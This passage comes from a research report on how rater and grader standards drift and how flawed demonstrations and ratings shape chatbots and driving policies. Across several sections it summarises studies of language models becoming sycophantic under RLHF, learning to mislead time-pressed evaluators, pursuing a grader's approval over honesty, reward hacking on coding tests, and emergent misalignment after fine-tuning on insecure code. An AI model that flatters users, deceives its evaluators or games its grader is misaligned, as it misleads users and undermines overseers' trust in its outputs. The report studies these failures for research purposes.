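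A shorter time limit is harder to classify. A September 2025 Guardian investigation, quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), describes a GlobalLogic rater whose limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15 about six months after she started. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate around 500 words, sometimes more. The new limit was an explicit change, but if raters coped by checking fewer claims and accepting more unverified answers, their standard for accepting answers drifted even though the guideline stayed the same.

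Sometimes the guidelines allow raters to check less. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* covers an earlier period, when Google's chatbot was called Bard. Raters sometimes had only three minutes for an answer, and their instructions said they did not need to do a "rigorous fact check", so they could approve an unverified answer without breaking the rules.

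OpenAI's raters work from detailed guides, some of which leaked in 2026. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes how contractors read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and critique several possible replies. One guide asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and the documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. Raters must judge how much warmth is appropriate, and without older versions of the guides, outsiders can't tell whether the company has changed this standard. OpenAI replied on privacy, saying that a filter tries to remove personal details before contractors see a conversation. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

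Some of these grades may come from AI models instead of people. The news site 404 Media reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Where contractors do this without getting caught, the acceptance standard is partly another model's, and it could change whenever that model is updated.

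*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of data workers by the Communications Workers of America union, found that more than half of those with an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work. In the same survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Insecure contracts may also make standards less stable. A GlobalLogic rater quoted by Business Standard estimated that nearly 80% of her colleagues on the project were on contracts without benefits or paid leave. If many of them leave, the team's standard could shift, as it did among exam markers when newcomers joined.

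None of these reports measures what happened to the ratings, and the workers in them are not a random sample. People with grievances are more likely to talk to a reporter or answer a union's survey, while others may keep quiet out of fear. Fortune (2025) reported on a union complaint that GlobalLogic had illegally silenced Google raters who discussed their pay. The accounts are good evidence that tight limits and changing rules exist, but weak evidence of how common they are.

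Outsiders would need a company's guidelines and dated labels to see whether a new time limit made raters more lenient, but companies rarely publish their guidelines. A company could test this by giving the same answers, some with known errors, to two randomly chosen groups of raters, one with 30 minutes per task and the other with 15.

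## What raters of language models reward and overlook

Ratings of chatbot answers shape a model either through imitation of answers that people wrote or chose, or through reinforcement learning (RL) against a reward model. If raters miss a flaw, a model trained by imitation shows it about as often as the accepted answers do, but RL can make it far more common than it was in the rated data.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes fine-tuning ChatGPT's models on "ideal responses written by humans or existing models", then training them by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users.

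*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites Gao and colleagues, who found that optimising too hard against an imperfect reward model can make a model worse at its real task. It also cites Rafailov and colleagues, who found a related problem in methods that train directly on comparisons between answers. This report counts training on preference data as imitation only when the model learns to copy the chosen answers.

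### Confident errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate 900 texts for overall quality and another group to mark specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up online, marked factual errors, and the researchers checked some of the answers themselves.

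| Style | Crowdworkers marked as false | Researchers found false | Errors left after removing marked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | At least 6% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | At least 17% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | At least 23% |

The last column shows what a model would copy if a developer used these crowdworkers as a filter. It is calculated from the other two columns, on the generous assumption that every answer the crowdworkers marked as false really was false. The researchers' own figures rest on about 60 answers per style, so 24.6% is only about 14 answers, but the crowdworkers' lower error counts for authoritative answers are hard to explain by chance alone.

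The evidence about RL is weaker. Ratings of assertiveness and quality were strongly correlated (0.68), so a reward model trained on quality ratings could learn to favour assertive answers. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was also more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same quality. Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores without RLHF, but the models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the comparison preliminary.

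They also found that crowdworkers who went through the list of errors first gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely. A company could therefore change what its raters count as good by adding a checklist to the rating form, even if the scale stays the same.

### Agreement with the user

Raters can also favour answers that tell users what they already believe. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, then used those features to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, although no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

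The researchers then collected 266 common misconceptions and compared persuasive answers that agreed with them to answers that explained the mistake. Crowdworkers without internet access usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. This was a hard test because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

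Optimizing for the reward model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to overpraise work that users liked and to repeat users' mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of several answers from an earlier model, repeated mistakes became less common. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so imitation probably contributed to it.

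More recent work suggests that raters like flattery less than these results imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

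| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's data) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, which Sharma and colleagues had also used, much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right. The preference looks more worrying in Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured agreement most strongly on moral claims that were wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these ratings, but they point out that even rewarding agreement with users who are right could teach a reward model that agreeing is good in general.

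Chatbot Arena's voters rate answers to their own questions. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts, because these raters share the misconceptions in the prompts. The figures for wrong moral claims fit this conjecture, but the three datasets also differ in their tasks, raters and answers.

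### When a bias in ratings grows

Shapira and colleagues work out when such a bias gets into the reward and when RL then amplifies it. Take a prompt that states a false belief, and let p be the chance that the model agrees with it before RL. As in the rater-state example, idealised RL multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is its reward and λ the strength of the penalty for changing the model, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The chance of agreement changes by

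p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/λ) over agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the model almost never agrees with the false belief to begin with, p(1 − p) is close to zero and little changes unless the difference in rewards is very large.

With a strong penalty, only the average rewards matter. Agreement then increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. To find out when ratings produce such a gap, let P be the chance that raters prefer a particular agreeing answer to a particular correcting one, and define

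B = average of log(P / (1 − P)) over all such pairs.

If the reward model can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, the gap in average reward equals B. If it can't, a gap in favour of agreement is certain only when B exceeds a margin that depends on the reward model's error.

B can be negative even if raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose the model agrees half the time. For nine out of ten agreeing answers, raters choose the answer over any correction 55% of the time. The tenth is so bad that they choose it only 1% of the time. B is then about −0.28, because raters reject the tenth answer strongly enough to outweigh their mild preference for the others.

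The same ratings can lead to very different models:

| How the developer uses the ratings | How often the model agrees |
|---|---|
| Copying the winner of each comparison | 49.6% |
| RL with a strong penalty (λ = 10) | 49.5% |
| RL with a moderate penalty (λ = 1) | 52.4% |
| RL with a weak penalty (λ = 0.1) | 87.0% |

Training a model to imitate the answers raters preferred barely changes how often it agrees with users. Reinforcement learning with a weak penalty first eliminates the terrible answers, then keeps amplifying the small advantage of the agreeing answers that remain. Someone auditing the ratings could easily miss the risk that this training increases agreement, because they would find that agreeing answers lost slightly more comparisons than they won.

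Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on prompts containing a wrong answer or an unjustified challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers also generated several ordinary answers to each prompt and picked the one with the highest score. As the theory predicts, increasing the number of answers to pick from made agreement more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less common on the others. Because the researchers used existing reward models, the experiment doesn't show that a bias among raters caused the differences in score.

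The mathematics applies to any unwanted property of an output, not just agreement. If a driving planner learned by RL from raters' scores, training could amplify the raters' slight preference for smooth rolling stops in the same way.

### Answers that evaluators cannot check in time

RL might also make wrong answers harder for people to detect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models by imitation and then by RL. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after RL without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for a question about a long story and ten for a computer program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

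| Task | Source of the reward in RL | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Model of people's verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Story questions | Model of Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% and 47.9% |

RL made the outputs barely more correct, but the rate at which graders accepted bad items (a_v in the filtering formula) rose by 18 to 24 points under the same working conditions. Some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote and were also harder to read. Each model had already been trained by imitation, so the change came from RL.

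The story results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received none of the story. They reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, this time using full stories and a newer language model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When the stories were cut as before, the newer model stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators.

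*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that truncating inputs is common in RL, and that they deliberately hid the story from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long text either. This reasonably defends the experiment as a model of hurried graders, but not as evidence about RLHF in general. If the reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, a policy can increase its reward only by being more persuasive. In the corrected run, right answers were rewarded.

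The programming result has held up better. The critics found that training had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. They did not rerun that experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The critics accept that user feedback has taught commercial models to mislead people. The best-documented case of user approval encouraging bad behaviour is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

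The GPT-4o update added a reward signal to reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had already blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

User approval also helped the update get released. In a trial, a small group of users seemed to like the new model, and it did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, although none of the evaluations used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial measured whether users liked the answers, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model had learned to please them.

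OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures that separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes. It also gave no sign that users' standards had shifted. The change was in how much their approval counted, so this was closer to a new guideline than to label drift, even though nobody intended the result.

### Models that follow the grader

A model trained by RL may come to pursue the grader's approval itself, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking. This is difficult to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that pursues approval behaves just like one that pursues the developer's goals.

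The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by giving copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the automated grader favoured finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership favoured honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models behaved, so the models could not copy behaviour from them.

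Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. The tested models were intermediate versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader valued finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader valued honesty |
|---|---|---|
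| Earlier in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Later in RL | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the earlier version and 68 in the later one. The researchers also tested choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or OpenAI's leadership, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than others. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

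The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party, and it identified the right party in short coding tasks. The main result still comes from one training run and from coding tasks, and the versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released. As a hint of something similar elsewhere, Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

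Reward-seeking is a problem of RL because an RL-trained model earns reward through its own outputs, and working out what the grader wants can increase that reward in every task. In behaviour cloning, the training target is always the recorded action. A driving policy that copies accepted clips can pick up the graders' tolerance for rolling stops, but it gains nothing by guessing who accepted the clips or why. A cloned policy could still learn reward-seeking if its demonstrations came from a model that already did it, which is possible for chatbots trained on other models' answers.

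Drift could also affect a reward-seeking model without any new ratings. If the model's behaviour depends on what it believes about its grader, learning that the grader had become more lenient could change that behaviour.

### AI graders

If the model and its instructions stay the same, an AI grader should give a clip much the same grade in March and September, apart from any randomness in its output. It doesn't get tired, feel sorry for a colleague or need to meet a quota, but it still needs a source for its standard.

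Some of the sycophancy in language models may come from old human ratings. Claude 2's reward model learned from a mixture of human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness, and it sometimes scored agreeing with the user above telling the truth. Sharma and colleagues made it less favourable to sycophancy by starting each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers. This is an easy way to correct a grader, but it also means a small edit to the instructions can change the standard for every later grade.

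Grading instructions written by another AI model can introduce an unrequested bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. One set included an instruction to favour answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers used RL to train two small language models, one with a grader that emphasised the value and the other with a grader that emphasised its opposite.

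After 1,000 training steps, models trained with the emphasised values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, against 36.9% for the others. The rate was higher for all 20 values. But the researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that such a bias can occur, but doesn't measure how often it does.

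The growth of the effect is more worrying than its size. The difference was 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps, 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, with no sign of levelling off. The model kept changing even though the instructions, and therefore the grader, stayed the same.

The main risk for imitation is that an AI grader turns a tendency among human graders into a fixed rule. Suppose again that 60% of driving clips contain a violation and that human graders accept 90% of compliant clips. A developer trains an AI grader on the human verdicts, and for each kind of clip it always gives the verdict that humans gave more often.

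| Violating clips that human graders accept | Violations left by human graders | Violations left by the AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0% |
| 60% | 50% | 60% |

If the humans' standard had slipped from the first row to the second between March and September, an AI grader trained on the March verdicts would remove every violation and one trained on the September verdicts would remove none, though both would look perfectly consistent.

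Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured sycophancy with an AI grader that matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples. A check like this shows that a grader fits the standard those judges held when they gave their verdicts. A driving project would need to test its grader on anchor clips with reference grades that follow the written guideline, and repeat the test whenever it changed the grader's model or instructions.

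## Training experiments with flawed demonstrations

A lenient grade does harm only if the policy repeats the fault that the grader accepted. Researchers can conveniently test this with robot arms by training one policy on good demonstrations and another on flawed ones, then counting how often each completes the task.

### Better and worse demonstrators

For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues had six people operate simulated robot arms remotely. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each gave 50 demonstrations per task. The datasets, known as robomimic, are still in use. The table shows how often policies succeeded at placing a can in a bin or a square nut on a rod. The policies "with memory" could also use earlier observations.

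| Demonstrators | Can, plain cloning | Can, with memory | Nut, plain cloning | Nut, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Adequate | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Experienced | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Experienced and inexperienced | 76.0% | 100.0% | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Plain cloning performed much worse when trained on data from inexperienced demonstrators, and adding their data to the experienced operators' data also lowered its performance. Policies with memory improved on the nut task when the same data was added. The mixed set had twice as many demonstrations, and even clumsy ones show many correct movements, so the extra data may have outweighed the loss of quality.

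The researchers grouped demonstrations by the operator's experience instead of grading each one. They measured only whether the robot finished the task, and a driving policy could score perfectly on that kind of measure while rolling through every stop sign.

### Letting a program choose the demonstrations

More recent studies select individual demonstrations automatically. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) started with demonstrations that had all succeeded, so filtering by outcome would have removed none. They trained a policy on the whole set and let it attempt the task. They then trained a small classifier to recognize arm positions typical of failed attempts, discarded the demonstrations that resembled failures, and trained again on the rest.

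*CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several selection methods on the robomimic data, where the differences between operators arose naturally. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) planted faults in 40% of the demonstrations of a simulated pick-and-place task. In one version, the gripper let go of the object halfway to its destination.

| Experiment | What decided which demonstrations to keep | Success with all of them | Success after selection |
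|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, square nut | The policy's own successes and failures | 79.9% | 94.4% |
| *CuraEval*, square nut, 75% kept | The policy's own successes and failures | 79.7% | 82.0% |
| *CuraEval*, square nut, 50% kept | Short duration | 79.7% | 76.5% |
| Bedi, dropped objects | Similarity to other demonstrations | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| Bedi, dropped objects | Smoothness | 36.0% | 27.3% |

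None of these selections used a human grade. Chen and colleagues also tested their method on four tasks with real robots, and success rose by an average of almost 30 percentage points. The method tended to discard demonstrations that approached a strawberry from above or gripped a pen by the edge of its cap. These techniques worked for people, but the robot could not copy them reliably. The researchers note that annotators may struggle to recognise such demonstrations. A grader who marks them as good because the demonstrator succeeded would misjudge what the policy will learn.

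*CuraEval* reports less encouraging results. The shortest half of the demonstrations trained a better policy than a random half did (76.5% against 70.7%), but no selection significantly beat the full dataset. Keeping the shortest three quarters at first appeared to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%, but the gain disappeared when the researchers changed which stage of training they reported, the number of test attempts and the random seed for testing. The same training runs then gave 80.5% without selection and 79.5% with it. Modest gains remain possible, since the confidence interval for the selection that scored 82.0% runs from 1.5 points below the full dataset to 6.1 points above it.

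The two studies may differ because Chen and colleagues mixed human demonstrations of the nut task with scripted ones, some of which used techniques that the policy handled badly. Ordinary differences between six people may harm the policy less, so filtering would help less.

*CuraEval* also casts doubt on what some quality scores measure. Sojib and colleagues report that their ranking by jerkiness, described earlier, consistently improves policies. The version tested in *CuraEval* adds up the motion's power over all frequencies. Shuffling the recorded positions doesn't change this sum, so the score doesn't distinguish smooth motion from jerky motion. On the nut task, it ranked demonstrations almost exactly by duration (a rank correlation of 0.999). On driving clips, such a score would favour a rolling stop simply because it takes less time.

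### Faults that average out and faults that do not

Bedi compared the dropped objects with milder faults, such as trembling or a recording that ended early. The milder faults cut success from 72.0% to 55.3%, and a filter for unusual motion restored it to 71.3%. The drops cut success from 62.7% to 36.0%, and the best of seven filters recovered less than half of the loss. The smoothness score ranked a demonstration with a drop above a clean one about three quarters of the time. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each condition had only three training runs.

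Bedi's explanation is that random wobble cancels out over many demonstrations, while the same wrong action at the same point does not. The results also allow a rough check of the theory that an imitator learns the average of its demonstrators. A policy that dropped the object in 40% of attempts, and otherwise did as well as the one trained on clean data, would succeed 37.6% of the time, close to the measured 36.0%. The match could be a coincidence, because Bedi counted successes and not drops, and a policy of this type normally predicts an average action instead of sampling one.

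Checking whether the object arrived would have revealed these drops, but a similar check on a car would not reveal a rolling stop, because the car still reaches its destination.

### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

If a few people account for most of the mistakes, a developer can try to give their demonstrations less influence. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate each person's skill while the policy is learning, using only a record of who gave which demonstration. When there are |A| possible actions, they assume that a demonstrator takes action a in situation s with probability

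ρ · π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / |A|

where π* is the best policy and ρ is the demonstrator's skill in that situation. Someone with a ρ of 1 follows the best policy, and someone with a ρ of 0 acts at random. Training looks for the policy and the skill levels that together make the recorded actions most probable. For continuous movements, lower skill means a wider spread around the best action.

On the robomimic nut task, this method averaged 66.4% success over seven combinations of operators, compared with 61.6% for a cloned policy with memory. Both methods reached 78.0% when they used all six operators' data. The method also correctly ranked five groups of chess players by strength without seeing their ratings.

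The formula assumes that mistakes scatter evenly around one best policy and that, given the situation and the skill levels, one person's mistake does not make another's more likely. A shared habit violates these assumptions. Suppose a driver at a junction can only stop or roll through. If stopping is best, the formula implies that a driver with skill ρ rolls through (1 − ρ)/2 of the time, which is never more than half. But if nine drivers roll through 80% of empty junctions and a tenth driver always stops, a model fitted only to those junctions labels rolling through as best, the nine drivers as skilled and the tenth as acting at random.

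Beliaev and colleagues' model also does not account for drift, because they assume that each demonstrator's behaviour is fixed. A driver who became careless in September would get one estimate for the whole year. If graders had already removed some of that driver's clips, the estimate would partly reflect the graders' standard.

### An expert that brakes later

Demonstrations with equally good outcomes can train policies that differ greatly in safety. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) trained policies in the driving simulator CARLA to imitate PDM-Lite, a rule-based program with information that the car's sensors may lack. By default, PDM-Lite slowed down early for a pedestrian about to step into the road, even if a parked vehicle hid them from the camera. The researchers adjusted it to brake later and harder, when the pedestrian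 was easier to see, and to stop about four metres away.

Policies trained on the adjusted driving had about a quarter as many collisions with pedestrians. PDM-Lite's own rate of such collisions did not change.

The likely reason is that the later braking happened when a pedestrian was visible directly ahead, so the policy could learn to associate the pedestrian with braking. The early braking required predicting where someone might appear. A policy that failed to predict this would end up closer to the pedestrian, and moving faster, than PDM-Lite ever had been, with no demonstration of what to do next.

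A grader who judged the drives by their outcome would have rated both versions equally, since PDM-Lite hit no more pedestrians in one than in the other. A grader who valued comfort might have preferred the early, gentle braking and chosen the data that trained the more dangerous policy. To see the problem, a grader would have to check whether the recording showed the reason for each action. The same problem could arise with human demonstrations, since human drivers also react to things that a camera may miss, but this experiment used only a simulated expert.

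Zimmerlin and colleagues also found that a policy can learn to stop badly from good demonstrations. Their training method originally gave less weight to braking because it was the most common speed class in the data. Much of the braking data showed cars waiting at red lights, but some showed cars coming to a halt at stop signs. Removing the weights raised the average driving score from 82 to 85 out of 100. The researchers believe that the low weight had let the policy ignore short periods of braking. A trained policy may therefore make rolling stops even if graders did not accept them.

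### Training on driving that obeys the signs

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planners obey 34 kinds of traffic sign in simulation. A planner passed only if it obeyed the sign being tested and reached its destination. Some tests gave the planner an incentive to break the rule, for example by making the prohibited road the shortest route.

| Planner | Access to the rule | Passed |
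|---|---|---|
| Eight standard planners | None | 2.9–9.0% |
| PlanT-2, one of the eight | None | 5.9% |
| PlanT-2 after further training | Receives the type of sign as an input | 72.3% |
| Eight "experts" | Software enforces the rule | 64.3–80.0% |

Only the experts had privileged access to the rule. These experts were the eight standard planners with added constraints, such as hard braking before a stop line. The retrained PlanT-2 had to work out the right action itself, although it did not have to recognise signs in camera images. When Smirnova and colleagues hid the sign type from PlanT-2 in a subset of the tests, its pass rate fell from 72.8% to 15.4%.

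The low scores of the standard planners are weak evidence about tolerated violations in human driving. Five of the eight follow a formula for keeping a safe distance, two learned by reinforcement learning, and only PlanT-2 learned by imitation. The planners also had no explicit access to the rules they were breaking.

The training data came from the experts' drives. An automatic checker rejected every drive that broke the rule or failed to arrive, and a formula then ranked the rest by speed and comfort. Speed therefore could not make up for a violation, although it can when a human grader gives one overall score. The retrained policy disobeyed the sign in only 3.4% of tests, and most of its failures were drives that obeyed the sign but never arrived.

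This is good evidence that imitation can teach a planner to follow rules if the demonstrations follow them and the planner's input includes which sign applies. It doesn't measure how much tolerated rule-breaking a planner would copy, because no comparison planner was trained on rule-breaking demonstrations with the same sign information.

In this experiment, the overall driving score was also a poor indicator of compliance. Across nine planners, it had a weak negative correlation with the pass rate (−0.20).

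### Bad examples in language-model training

Experiments on language models can show whether flaws in demonstrations of one task affect behavior on others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code could lead it to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice, which is called emergent misalignment. Later researchers mixed bad examples with good ones to find out how many bad ones are needed to cause it.

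In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples. The model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions when 25% of the examples were subtly wrong health advice, or when 75% were insecure code. Activity inside the model associated with toxic characters had already increased when 5% of the examples were bad, although behavioural tests found no misalignment at that level.

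Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment in four subject areas. In finance, health and law, they saw noticeable moral misalignment only when more than 75% of the examples were wrong, and in coding they saw none. Their paper is less useful on task performance because it calls the effect of 10–25% wrong examples dramatic in one place and insignificant in another.

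These thresholds depend heavily on the test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations, then asked them the usual test questions, first on their own and then with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Insecure code in the mixture | Model | Misaligned answers, plain question | Misaligned answers, Python format |
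|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even 5% insecure code had some effect when the question contained the cue. In another experiment, the models learned from recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. This resembles the earlier example of a driving policy that rolls through stop signs only at empty junctions.

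Training on good data afterwards may hide the fault in the same way. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with about 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling code could still bring out the misalignment after training on 10,000 harmless conversations. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that rapid recovery in its own experiments was largely an artefact of response length.

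The spread to other subjects is not inevitable either. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Stopping training early usually prevented it and reduced performance on the intended task by less than 10%.

### Milder cheating

A rolling stop breaks a rule while appearing to do the job, so it resembles a program written to pass particular tests without solving the general problem more than it resembles a poisonous recipe. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive, although they scored 0% on the main test of misalignment. The researchers present this as an early study of what happens when cheating earns reward, so it bears only indirectly on imitation. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, which also used reinforcement learning, cheating remained tied to its context and spread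 little.

Fine-tuning experiments also provide some evidence of spread. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tested models on coding exploits that were not in their training examples. One exploit involved replacing a program's real functions with stand-ins, and two models showed some ability to find it only after fine-tuning.

Removing every demonstration that ends in cheating may not stop a model from learning to cheat. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, the researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini in a way that encouraged cheating, kept only the solutions that did not cheat, and trained models on them without the prompt. GPT-4o cheated more after this training. Azarbal, one of the researchers, notes that this can happen even when the training and test problems come from the same source.

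The accepted solutions contained the model's reasoning as well as its code. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, so the training probably taught GPT-4o to think about cheating. The dataset had only 146 examples, so the researchers could check many by hand and remove two or three cheats that an AI judge had missed. The result also depended on how often the model cheated before training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often, cheated less afterward, though still more than after training that kept the original prompt.

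A grader of driving clips could make a similar mistake. Suppose a driver approaches a stop sign intending to roll through and stops only because another car appears. The grader would be right to pass the clip on the full stop, but training on it also teaches the policy to approach too fast.

### From planted faults to a drifting standard

Most of these researchers chose the fault and how much of the data contained it, and none let human graders' standards for accepting demonstrations drift. This matters little for the last step, training a policy on the accepted demonstrations, because the training program receives the clips without any record of why they were accepted. The same clips will produce much the same policy whether a researcher added the faults deliberately or tired graders let them through.

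The evidence that policies copy consistent faults is therefore relevant to drift, but it doesn't reliably show how often they copy them. The robot experiments report how often the task succeeded, and the language-model experiments mostly report broad misalignment, rather than how often the policy repeated the particular fault in its demonstrations.

The experiments also don't show which faults people would accept in demonstrations as their standards shift. Researchers usually fix the share of bad examples in advance, so their results don't include the acceptance rates required for the filtering formula.

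A company with old clips could run the missing experiment. The same graders would judge one pool of clips in March and again in September. The company would then train several policies on equal numbers of accepted clips from each round and measure their wheel speed at the stop line. If acceptance of rolling stops rose from 10% to 20%, as in the earlier example, a policy that samples its actions should roll about 11 percentage points more often. A policy that always takes the most likely action would behave the same after either round, so the company should also record the probability each policy assigns to rolling.

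## Audits of public driving datasets

Public recordings of traffic give rough estimates of a value used in the filtering formula, the share of violations in the recordings before grading. Some public datasets also include scores or labels that developers train on, so outside researchers can check how much rule-breaking was scored or labeled as acceptable.

### How often recorded drivers break rules

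The most useful figures on stop signs come from *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections* (2022), a health study that recorded everyday driving to investigate type 1 diabetes. Drivers did not make a full stop in 1,864 of 3,004 encounters with stop signs (62%), close to the 60% assumed in the earlier calculations. Half of all encounters were rolling stops. The researchers excluded approaches interrupted by other vehicles or pedestrians, so the 62% figure applies best to quiet junctions like the one in our clip.

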